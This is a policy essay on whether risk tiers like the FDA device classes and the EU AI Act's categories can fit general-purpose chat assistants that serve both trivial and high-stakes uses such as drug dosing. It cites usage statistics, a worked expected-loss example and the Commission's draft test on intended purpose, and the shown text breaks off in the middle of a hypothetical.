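# Risk tiers for AI applications when one general-purpose model serves trivial and critical uses

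## How risk tiers work and what a general-purpose model is

Risk tiers are legal categories that set a company's duties by how much harm the use of its product could cause. American law has sorted medical devices into tiers since 1976. Companies that make pacemakers face much stricter rules than companies that make elastic bandages, because a defective pacemaker can kill. The European Union based the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, on the same idea.

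Risk tiers suit products that do one job. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can write, translate, summarise, program and answer questions on nearly any subject, and companies build it into many kinds of products. A parent can ask a chat assistant that runs on such a model for a birthday poem, then for the right dose of paracetamol for a child with a fever. A bad poem does no harm, but a dose several times too high can damage the child's liver. If the law gives the assistant a single tier, that tier will seem too strict for the poem or too lax for the dose.

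### The FDA's three classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has defined about 1,700 generic types of device across 16 medical specialties and put each type in one of three classes, based on how much control is needed to assure safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer finds its product's class by looking up the matching type.

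Class I covers the lowest-risk devices. Their manufacturers must meet the "general controls", which apply to every medical device sold in the US. These include registering the business and its devices with the FDA, following quality-management rules and reporting adverse events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker of an elastic bandage, a Class I device, can sell it without notifying the FDA beforehand, under an exemption described in the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. About three quarters of Class I devices have such an exemption.

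Class II, which includes the clinical mercury thermometer, covers what the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page calls moderate to high risk. The general controls still apply, and the FDA adds "special controls" for the type of device, such as performance standards or particular label warnings. Unless the type is exempt, the manufacturer must also file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance test results.

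A device is in Class III if it sustains or supports life, is implanted, or presents a "potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury", in the words of FDA slides on classification. The maker of a Class III device, such as an implantable pacemaker, needs premarket approval, the most demanding route to market. It must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, rather than just show that it resembles an older product.

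A new type of device with no entry among the 1,700 would fall into Class III, the highest-risk class, whatever it does. Its maker can then ask for a "De Novo" classification, which FDA slides describe as a risk-based way of moving novel devices down to Class I or II.

A device's class depends on its intended use as well as on the device itself. The FDA gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A label that recommends the scalpel "for making incisions in the cornea" adds a more specialised use, and the FDA considers such additions when it classifies a device. The agency determines what a product is for from labels, sales talk and other evidence, which raises legal difficulties of its own.

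The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices under this scheme by June 2026, the first in 1995. Most were in Class II, and most were for radiology, cardiology or neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces free text or images. The nearest case was a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, which received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. These authorisations show that the classes can accommodate AI with a narrow medical task, but they are much weaker evidence about a model with no particular task. The scheme also evaluates a device at one moment and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, which is a poor fit for software that its makers keep updating. Since 2022, Congress has partly addressed this by letting manufacturers describe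 planned changes in their application and then make them without a new submission.

### The EU AI Act's four categories

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and covers AI in almost every sector. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* divide AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk.

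Practices with unacceptable risk are illegal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth, added when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach this ban without intending its system to produce such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This is something of an exception, because the Act mostly classifies systems by the purpose that the provider states.

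High-risk systems are legal, but before selling one, a provider must use data of adequate quality, build in logging and human oversight, draw up technical documentation, write instructions for the organisations that will use the system, and enter it in an EU database. The provider must also run a risk management system, which the *High-risk AI systems* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes as a continuous process over the system's whole life.

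The requirements in the transparency category are much lighter. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and a provider of software that generates pictures or text must make the output detectable as artificial. Organisations that publish deep fakes must disclose them. The assistant that wrote the birthday poem is subject to at least these requirements.

Everything else is minimal risk, and the Act places no product requirements on it. In its answers, the Commission puts 85% of AI systems in this group, an estimate made while officials were preparing the 2021 proposal. That was before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is a poor guide to a market in which one assistant does the work of many separate programs. Some legal duties still apply to this group. As amended, Article 4 of the Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support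 their staff's understanding of AI, and data protection and consumer law continue to apply.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three categories instead of four, because legal scholars have argued that transparency is not a separate level of risk. The argument has some force, since a chatbot that screens job applicants can be subject to both the high-risk duties and the disclosure duty, which would be odd if these belonged to separate levels of risk.

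### The two routes into high risk

An AI system can become high-risk through the regulated-product route or through a list of uses.

The product route is based on Annex I, a list of existing EU product-safety laws that includes the two regulations on medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system must meet two conditions under Article 6 of the Act. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

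The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. An AI component that only adds convenience, assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, under which the machinery law itself will contain most of the AI requirements.

The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary from a software consultancy, gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, scores exams or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk. Medical advice has no heading of its own in Annex III, so medical software qualifies as high-risk mainly through Annex I.

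Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents its reasoning, registers the system, and gives the documents to the authorities if they ask.

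### What the two schemes share

The American and European schemes differ in scope and vocabulary, but both start with a statement of what the product is for. The FDA looks to the intended use. In the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider's intended purpose is the checklist item right after whether the product is an AI system. Both schemes judge how much harm the product could do only after its purpose is stated, and the maker's duties increase with the potential harm.

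That judgement comes before anyone uses the product. In the United States the FDA makes it, one type of device at a time. In the EU the Parliament and the Council made most of it when they wrote the prohibitions and Annex III. Gasiola and colleagues say the result rests on an abstract risk assessment. The lawmakers asked how dangerous exam scoring or credit scoring is in general, without looking at any particular program. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it carries at least as much risk as those already there, and must review the list every year.

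The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. But Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it, either in the Commission's original impact assessment or in its later guidelines. They read the Act as putting severity first. They also warn of "risk hacking". A provider that can choose how to measure its own system's risk has a reason to choose a method that yields a low tier, and the exemption in Article 6(3) leaves room for that.

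Their example of emotion recognition shows how much purpose matters, since the same technique can be legal or illegal depending on its use. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. Gasiola and colleagues place these permitted uses in the high-risk category.

Judging risk in advance lets a manufacturer know its duties before it invests, and lets the regulator act before anyone is injured. This is harder for products that nobody foresaw, and the two schemes have opposite defaults for them. An unfamiliar medical device in the United States starts in the top class, while an unfamiliar use of AI in Europe starts at the bottom if it matches nothing in the Act's lists. The American default is less protective than it sounds, because it applies only to products that meet the legal definition of a device, and a chat assistant sold for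 general use may never meet it.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

For general-purpose AI, the Act's main distinction is between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, in practice a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. On its own it is of little use to a parent or a doctor. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, the example given in the Act's recitals. The Act calls a model general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other products. A general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, is a finished product that is built on such a model and can itself serve many purposes.

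The boundary between models and systems is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, argues that terms from older kinds of machine learning fit today's language models badly. Even the word "model" comes from programs that represented some outside phenomenon, which a chat assistant's network does not obviously do. The boundary matters because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different obligations.

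Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A software company uses the API to build a tool for hospitals. It adds a user interface, a link to patient records and its own standing instructions to the model, and markets the tool for calculating children's drug doses. A hospital buys the tool, and its doctors use it on the ward.

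Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the AI system. The Act also calls the company a "downstream provider" because it has integrated a model into its system. The hospital is a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. In this chain, classification into a risk tier can start from the medical purpose the company has stated in its marketing.

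Now suppose the hospital doesn't buy that tool, and a doctor puts the same dosing question to a general chat assistant the hospital subscribes to. The developer is now the provider of both the model and the system, and the hospital is still a deployer. The company that stated a medical purpose in writing is no longer involved, even though the doctor may be getting the same answer from the same model. The hospital may still have further obligations, because under the Act a deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties.

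The parent at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes anyone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity". When the parent asks about paracetamol, the only organisation with duties under the Act is the developer, as provider of the model and the assistant.

These roles explain why the Act has no category for high-risk models. Its four risk categories apply to systems, while Chapter V covers general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added that chapter while negotiating over the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk concerns large-scale harm and does not depend on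 whether a particular user asks for a poem or a drug dose.

### When the EU rules apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment delayed the stages that matter most for risk tiers. The amended Article 113 sets the two dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
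| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 and the product-related duties a year later, so the delay is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is legally presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliament note, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only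 one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management.

As of December 2026, a company that sells CV-sorting software in the EU does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, and no authority has enforced them. Claims about how well the European tiers handle general-purpose models are still based on readings of the law and experience with other products.

If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. It is fairly clear when a conventional product's design has changed, but a company whose tool runs on someone else's general-purpose model will have to decide whether switching to a newer version of that model counts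 as a significant design change.

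## Why the severity of an error depends on the use

Both the American and the European schemes start from a product's purpose, and a general-purpose model can serve thousands of purposes. This leads to a short argument against giving it a risk tier:

1. A risk tier attaches to a product.
2. The harm that an error could do in the product's use determines the tier.
3. A general-purpose model has no single use, and an error does far more harm in some of its uses than in others.
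4. One tier for the whole model is therefore too strict for most of its uses or too lax for a few.

The FDA's classes and the AI Act's categories assign risk tiers to products according to potential harm. Figures on how people use chat assistants support the claim that one general-purpose model serves many different uses. This variety would cause no trouble for the tiers if an error did about the same harm in every use.

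The conclusion also assumes that strict duties cause delay or expense. If premarket approval were free and instant, a legislature could put every model in the top tier and nobody would be worse off. But the developer of a chat assistant in the FDA's top class would need scientific evidence for poems, recipes and tax questions, and people who only wanted a poem would have to wait or pay for it. Someone who thinks these burdens are small compared with an injury to a child can still accept the over-strict tier, and the argument does not prove them wrong.

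### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chat assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 940,000 are trivial, such as a request for a party invitation. Another 50,000 are for health information, such as how long a cold usually lasts. The remaining 10,000 lead to a serious decision, such as how much medicine to give a child or whether to go to hospital. The model makes an error in 2% of requests of each kind. An error causes 1 unit of harm in a trivial request, 100 units in a request for health information and 10,000 units in a serious decision.

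The expected loss from each kind of request is the number of requests, times the error rate, times the cost of an error.

| Kind of request | Requests | Errors | Cost of one error | Expected loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 940,000 | 18,800 | 1 | 18,800 | 0.9% |
| Health information | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 4.7% |
| Serious decision | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 94.4% |
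| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | 2,118,800 | 100% |

Serious decisions make up 1% of the requests but about 94% of the expected loss. The expected loss averages about 2.1 units across all requests, 0.02 units for trivial requests and 200 units for serious decisions. If a regulator puts the assistant in a single tier, with duties that match the overall average, those duties will be roughly 100 times too heavy for the party invitation and roughly 100 times too light for the child's medicine.

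Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the expected loss. If the developer eliminated every error in trivial requests, accuracy would rise from 98% to 99.88%, but the expected loss would fall by less than 1%. Halving the errors in serious decisions would raise accuracy only to 98.01% but cut the expected loss by 47%. A tester could also easily miss the errors in serious decisions. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about ten such decisions, and there is an 82% chance that the sample would contain no errors in them.

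The 94% depends on the invented loss figures, but the general pattern is fairly robust. If an error in a serious decision caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10,000, serious decisions would still account for 63% of the total loss. The share is also 63% if the loss per error stays at 10,000 but the model is ten times more reliable on serious decisions than on everything else. With equal error rates, serious decisions cause less than half of the total loss only if an error in one is less than about 600 times as bad as an error in a party invitation, and an error that causes liver damage is surely worse than that.

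### What people ask chat assistants

OpenAI's best-known figures on how people use its chat assistant, ChatGPT, come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper it wrote with economists from Harvard and Duke. A language model sorted users' messages into topics using written instructions. According to United Nations University's summary of the paper, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, three topics made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, which included workout plans, creative ideas and tutoring, was the largest at about 29%. Seeking information had grown from 14% to 24%, while writing had declined from 36%.

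OpenAI has since applied the same instructions to newer messages, in a data series called OpenAI Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files of the October 2026 release, which cover 1,000,000 consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. In September 2026, practical guidance accounted for 28.1% of requests, writing for 21.4%, images and other media for 8.8%, and programming, mathematics and data analysis for 4.6%. Work-related requests made up 32.2%, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The sample excludes business accounts, people who declined to let OpenAI train on their data, and people who have deleted their accounts, so it would not include messages sent through a hospital's subscription.

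These categories group requests by topic and give little indication of the stakes. Practical guidance includes questions about health and fitness as well as questions about fixing a tap. A writing request may be for a birthday card or a letter contesting an eviction.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported, from anonymised message data, that healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. One in four weekly users asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations took place outside clinic hours. This share is high partly because OpenAI defined clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, so fifteen hours of every day fall outside them. Still, many people are asking when they would struggle to reach a doctor.

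The numbers have grown since then. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from the same month, reported that over 230 million people a week asked about health and wellness, a somewhat broader category. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million a week for health-related questions.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these figures, since it published them while promoting its health products. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is an independent source. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a consenting panel of 65,689 American adults. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2%. The share depends heavily on what counts as health, since a broader count that included emotional support put it at 22%. OpenAI's 5% does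 not contradict the 10.2%, because OpenAI measured the share of messages worldwide and Rutgers measured the share of American conversations.

Wrong answers can also hurt people on subjects other than health. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and that 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. A mistake in some of these could make a person lose money or legal status.

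None of these figures gives the share of requests that lead to a serious decision, but surveys give some indication. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of American adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. According to KFF data cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing the advice chatbots give about seeking care, 41% of these users said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. That is about 13% of all adults, close to Pew's 15%.

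The 5% share of requests for health information in the invented example is therefore realistic. The 1% share for serious decisions is still a guess, because the surveys measure how many people have made such requests at least once, not how often they make them.

### How the user changes the error rate

The example also assumes that the model errs equally often in every kind of use. This may not be true, since a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, found that results depended heavily on the person asking.

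*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of them, but participants who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than the control group.

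The models missed the condition about 5% of the time on their own, but people using them missed it at least 65% of the time. A regulator who tested only the models would have judged the tool very favourably, even though it gave these participants no measurable advantage.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the underlying problem the "preformulation gap". In a typical medical benchmark, someone picks out the relevant facts and puts them into words before the model receives the case. A parent with a feverish child has to do this alone, without knowing which facts matter. The paper proposes testing that stage, for example by checking whether a model asks key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

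The trial has two main limits as evidence about today's assistants. Participants worked through scenarios rather than their own illnesses, where they might have tried harder or panicked. The models also date from 2024, and developers have since released several better generations. OpenAI reports that it has trained its newer models to ask for missing context and recognise when someone needs urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks. These improvements address the right weakness, but OpenAI measures them mostly with scenarios and marking schemes it develops with physicians. A good mark on these tests does not show that a member of the public would understand the model's response and act correctly.

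Users' satisfaction does not settle the question either. In the Pew Research Center survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but someone reassured by a wrong answer might well say the same.

Mistakes about whether to seek care can also do harm in both directions. *CARE-Bench* distinguishes undertriage, where advice delays care that a person needs, from overtriage, where it sends someone to a clinic unnecessarily. A developer can't eliminate the harm by making an assistant recommend a doctor every time, because that would protect the few people in danger but cause many needless visits, much as a single strict tier protects a few uses but makes the model worse for the rest.

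### Rules and tests built for one task

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI that did one job, such as scoring loan applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that many rules and tests from that period depend on the AI having only one job.

The difference starts with how developers train the two kinds of system. They train a loan-scoring system to predict the outcomes of past applications. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words in enormous amounts of text. No customer wants that task done for its own sake, and the model's usefulness for other tasks is a by-product. Developers can later fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Wang and colleagues still count a fine-tuned model as general-purpose, because fine-tuning only modifies a model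 that already works for many tasks.

Single-task systems are easier to write rules for because one law can cover several kinds. Programs that score applicants for jobs, loans and rented flats all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. Colorado attempted to cover them together in 2024 with its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems.

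A general-purpose model can also screen job applicants, and then the same concerns apply. But when it writes a children's story, the concern is whether the content suits the child's age. When it drafts a legal document, the concerns are invented material and the confidentiality of client information, and when it writes software, they are security holes. A single rule for all these uses would have to ignore the details that make each one risky. The uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm. They describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

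Evaluation has a similar problem. To test a loan-scoring system, a tester can hold back some past applications from the training data and compare the system's predictions with what actually happened. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make such a test useful to a regulator. The test has an obvious target, the task the developers trained the system for. It has a definite scope, because the system will only receive loan applications. And other testers can reproduce it with the same data and measurements.

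A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Scores on these questions can be poor predictors of how well the model does a real task. Users can also type anything, so the range of possible inputs is open-ended. Results are also hard to rely on because rewording a request, or fine-tuning by another company, can markedly change the model's behaviour.

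Wang and colleagues add that testing a model in isolation leaves out the people and organisations around it. They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that a developer can't answer that well without knowing how people will use the model. The trial by Bean and colleagues illustrates their point, since the models' high scores in isolation predicted little about what happened once people were involved.

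This argument is more convincing against a single test of a whole model than against testing in general. OpenAI's health evaluations have a target and a scope because OpenAI chose one domain and asked physicians what a good answer looks like. A developer could do the same for tax, housing law and other subjects where mistakes are serious, but that would be expensive and would still miss uses that nobody had thought of. Even after a product is placed in a high tier, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe for its intended purpose, and without a purpose there is no agreed test of that.

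### Spreadsheets and knives

One objection is that society has long used general-purpose tools without putting them in risk tiers. A nurse can use the same spreadsheet program for a party budget and for drug doses. A kitchen knife can slice bread or kill someone. The FDA classifies a scalpel because its maker sells it for surgery, but does not classify an equally sharp kitchen knife. On this view, a chat assistant is another general-purpose tool, and whoever chooses a dangerous use is responsible for it.

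The law offers some support. Wang and colleagues explain that legal liability usually extends only to foreseeable harm, and that there is a general reluctance to blame the makers of general-purpose products with substantial lawful uses. Telephone companies and computer makers, for example, are not held liable for crimes that people plan by phone or on laptops.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in those examples the user intends harm and the telephone works as it should. When a parent asks for the right dose of paracetamol and gets the wrong one, the fault is in the answer, not in how the parent used the model.

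A chat assistant also supplies knowledge that a spreadsheet's user must already have. The nurse types in the formula for the dose, and the spreadsheet multiplies. If the formula is wrong, the nurse made the mistake and has the training to notice it. The parent gets the formula, the multiplication and the advice from the assistant, and may be unable to check any of them. Some evidence suggests that users rarely try. In a Rutgers University study of political conversations, users asked for evidence in 0.22% of the conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. These figures probably understate how often people check, because they may be more careful about medicine than about politics and may check an answer elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat.

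The developer of a chat assistant also keeps control of it after release, whereas a knife maker has no influence over a knife after selling it. The developer runs the assistant on its own or rented computers and can change its behaviour for everyone overnight. Wang and colleagues themselves reject the idea that developers should escape responsibility for what happens further along the chain, partly because developers keep this kind of control and partly because there are so few of them.

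Medical encyclopaedias and search engines are a harder comparison, because they also give health information to people who can't easily check it. A chat assistant differs from them in degree. It writes an answer for one person's circumstances, while an encyclopaedia gives every reader the same page. OpenAI promotes this feature and invites American users to connect their medical records so that ChatGPT can take their medications and laboratory results into account. The more closely an answer fits a particular patient, the more it resembles a doctor's advice rather than a reference book.

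The objection is therefore partly right. A product does not belong in a high tier just because it is general-purpose, and someone who asks an assistant to add up a column of figures is using it much like a spreadsheet. Whether that comparison holds depends on the use, and it fails when a person relies on the assistant for the substance of a serious decision.

### Who knows that a high-stakes use is happening

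A defender of risk tiers could accept all of this and reply that the law can assign tiers to uses rather than to the whole model. The AI Act already largely does this, and Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which rules generally target the applications of AI and their consequences. The poem and the paracetamol dose could then have different tiers even though they come from the same model, and the argument that one tier can't fit both would no longer apply.

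This reply removes the contradiction but creates a practical difficulty. A duty that depends on a use can only work if someone who has the duty knows about the use. This is easy with a purpose-built tool. A company that sells software for calculating children's drug doses knows what every request is for. With a general chat assistant, different people have different parts of the information about how it is being used.

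The user knows the most about how an answer will be used. The parent knows that the child has a fever and that the next step is to give medicine. But a parent at home has no duties under the AI Act, and may not realise which details make a question dangerous. *CARE-Bench* describes a user who reports a vague symptom. At that point, the stakes are unclear to both the user and the assistant. If the user then mentions weakness on one side of the body, the assistant should send them for emergency care at once, but brief self-care advice may be enough if they mention only a skipped meal and a quick recovery.

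A hospital that subscribes to a general assistant knows that its doctors have access to it, but may not know that one of them asked about a dose unless it keeps records of the conversations and someone reads them.

The wording of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. A request to multiply 15 by 12 could come from a child doing homework or from a parent working out a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. A question about how much of a drug is fatal could come from a crime novelist, a worried parent or someone in danger. A developer that treated every such request as high-stakes would be back to something like the single strict tier.

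Developers know a great deal about their users in aggregate. Wang and colleagues argue that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee. That is hard to defend for health, because OpenAI counts the people who ask about it, trains its models to answer them and has physicians test the answers. They make a narrower and more convincing point that particular outcomes may be unforeseeable even when the general area of use is predictable. OpenAI can predict that more than 300 million people will ask ChatGPT about health this week, but not which of them will act on a wrong answer.

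One way to learn more would be to give high-stakes uses a separate space, where both the user and the developer know what the conversation is about. OpenAI tried a version of this in early 2026, for convenience and not because of any risk tier, when it gave a limited group of users a separate health space inside ChatGPT. More than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, because health questions often came up during other tasks, such as planning meals around a food allergy. OpenAI then changed the product so that ChatGPT could use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. A law that applied stricter duties only to the health space would have covered fewer than 30% of these users' health conversations.

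## Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a chat assistant's risk tier depends on what its provider says the product is for, which the provider must decide before anyone types a request. This is simple for a company that sells CV-sorting software but much harder for one that advertises its assistant as help with almost anything.

Hiring illustrates the problem better than medicine because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use but has no heading for medical advice. Suppose a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a general chat assistant and asks for the five best candidates. Software built to rank candidates would be high-risk. Whether the assistant is also high-risk depends on whether this use is part of its intended purpose or a misuse.

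### Intended purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, in the setting and under the conditions the provider describes. The evidence for this is what the provider states in the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. The definition does not mention the user's intentions.

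Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that a provider can expect from normal human behaviour. This includes use in good faith. A recruiter who ranks candidates with an assistant sold only for drafting emails is misusing it in this sense, even if the recruiter is careful and fair.

The assistant is high-risk if its intended purpose includes ranking candidates, and its provider must then meet all the duties of that tier before selling it. Misusing the assistant to rank candidates does not affect the tier, even if thousands of recruiters do it every day. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose.

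Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management. A company that sells hiring software must therefore consider how recruiters might misuse it, but the provider of an email assistant has no such duty, even if recruiters regularly misuse it for hiring.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council's December 2022 position would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for foundation models, whatever their use.

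In a 2023 critique, *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that developers do not build generative AI for a specific context, so a law based on intended purpose would struggle to sort it into risk tiers. In another critique that year, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted to keep high-risk duties but attach them to concrete applications instead of the underlying model.

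The final law is closer to the second position. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the separate rules for models were added late in the negotiations. The risk tiers still depend on a system's intended purpose, which makes them hard to apply to a chat assistant that is subject to them but has no particular purpose.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a provider can set meaningful bounds on a system when it is deployed. They think this assumption is arguably workable for generative AI but fails for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. A chat assistant seems harder to bound than they allow, because its uses have no clear limit even if it never acts on its own.

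### The draft test for broad products

The Commission addressed such products in its draft guidelines, which it published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after they were due. Paragraph 12 contains a test that works roughly as follows:

1. Collect everything the provider has written about the product, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation.
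2. Check whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. If they do, check whether they also consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. If not, the Commission will deem the system to be intended for high-risk uses as well, which makes it high-risk. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.
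4. If the provider relies on an exclusion, compare it with the rest of the presentation. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing effectively promote the excluded use. Any limits should be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

Treating a use as intended partly because it is foreseeable is strange, since under Article 3(13) a foreseeable use can still be misuse. In the draft's defence, foreseeability is not enough by itself, because the provider must also have presented the product broadly. The European Commission reasons similarly in a footnote on hiring, where software for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person. The classification depends on what the provider claims for the product, and capability only helps in interpreting a broad claim.

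The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the May wording of paragraph 12 is the latest and could still change. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation even though it is not binding, so a provider that disagrees with it would need well-reasoned documentation.

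### Three versions of one assistant

Imagine three companies that sell the same assistant, with the same model and the same abilities, but describe it differently.

One company advertises its assistant "for everything" and excludes no uses. The assistant can rank CVs, and it is easy to foresee that employers will ask it to. Under paragraph 12, hiring is therefore part of the intended purpose and the assistant is high-risk.

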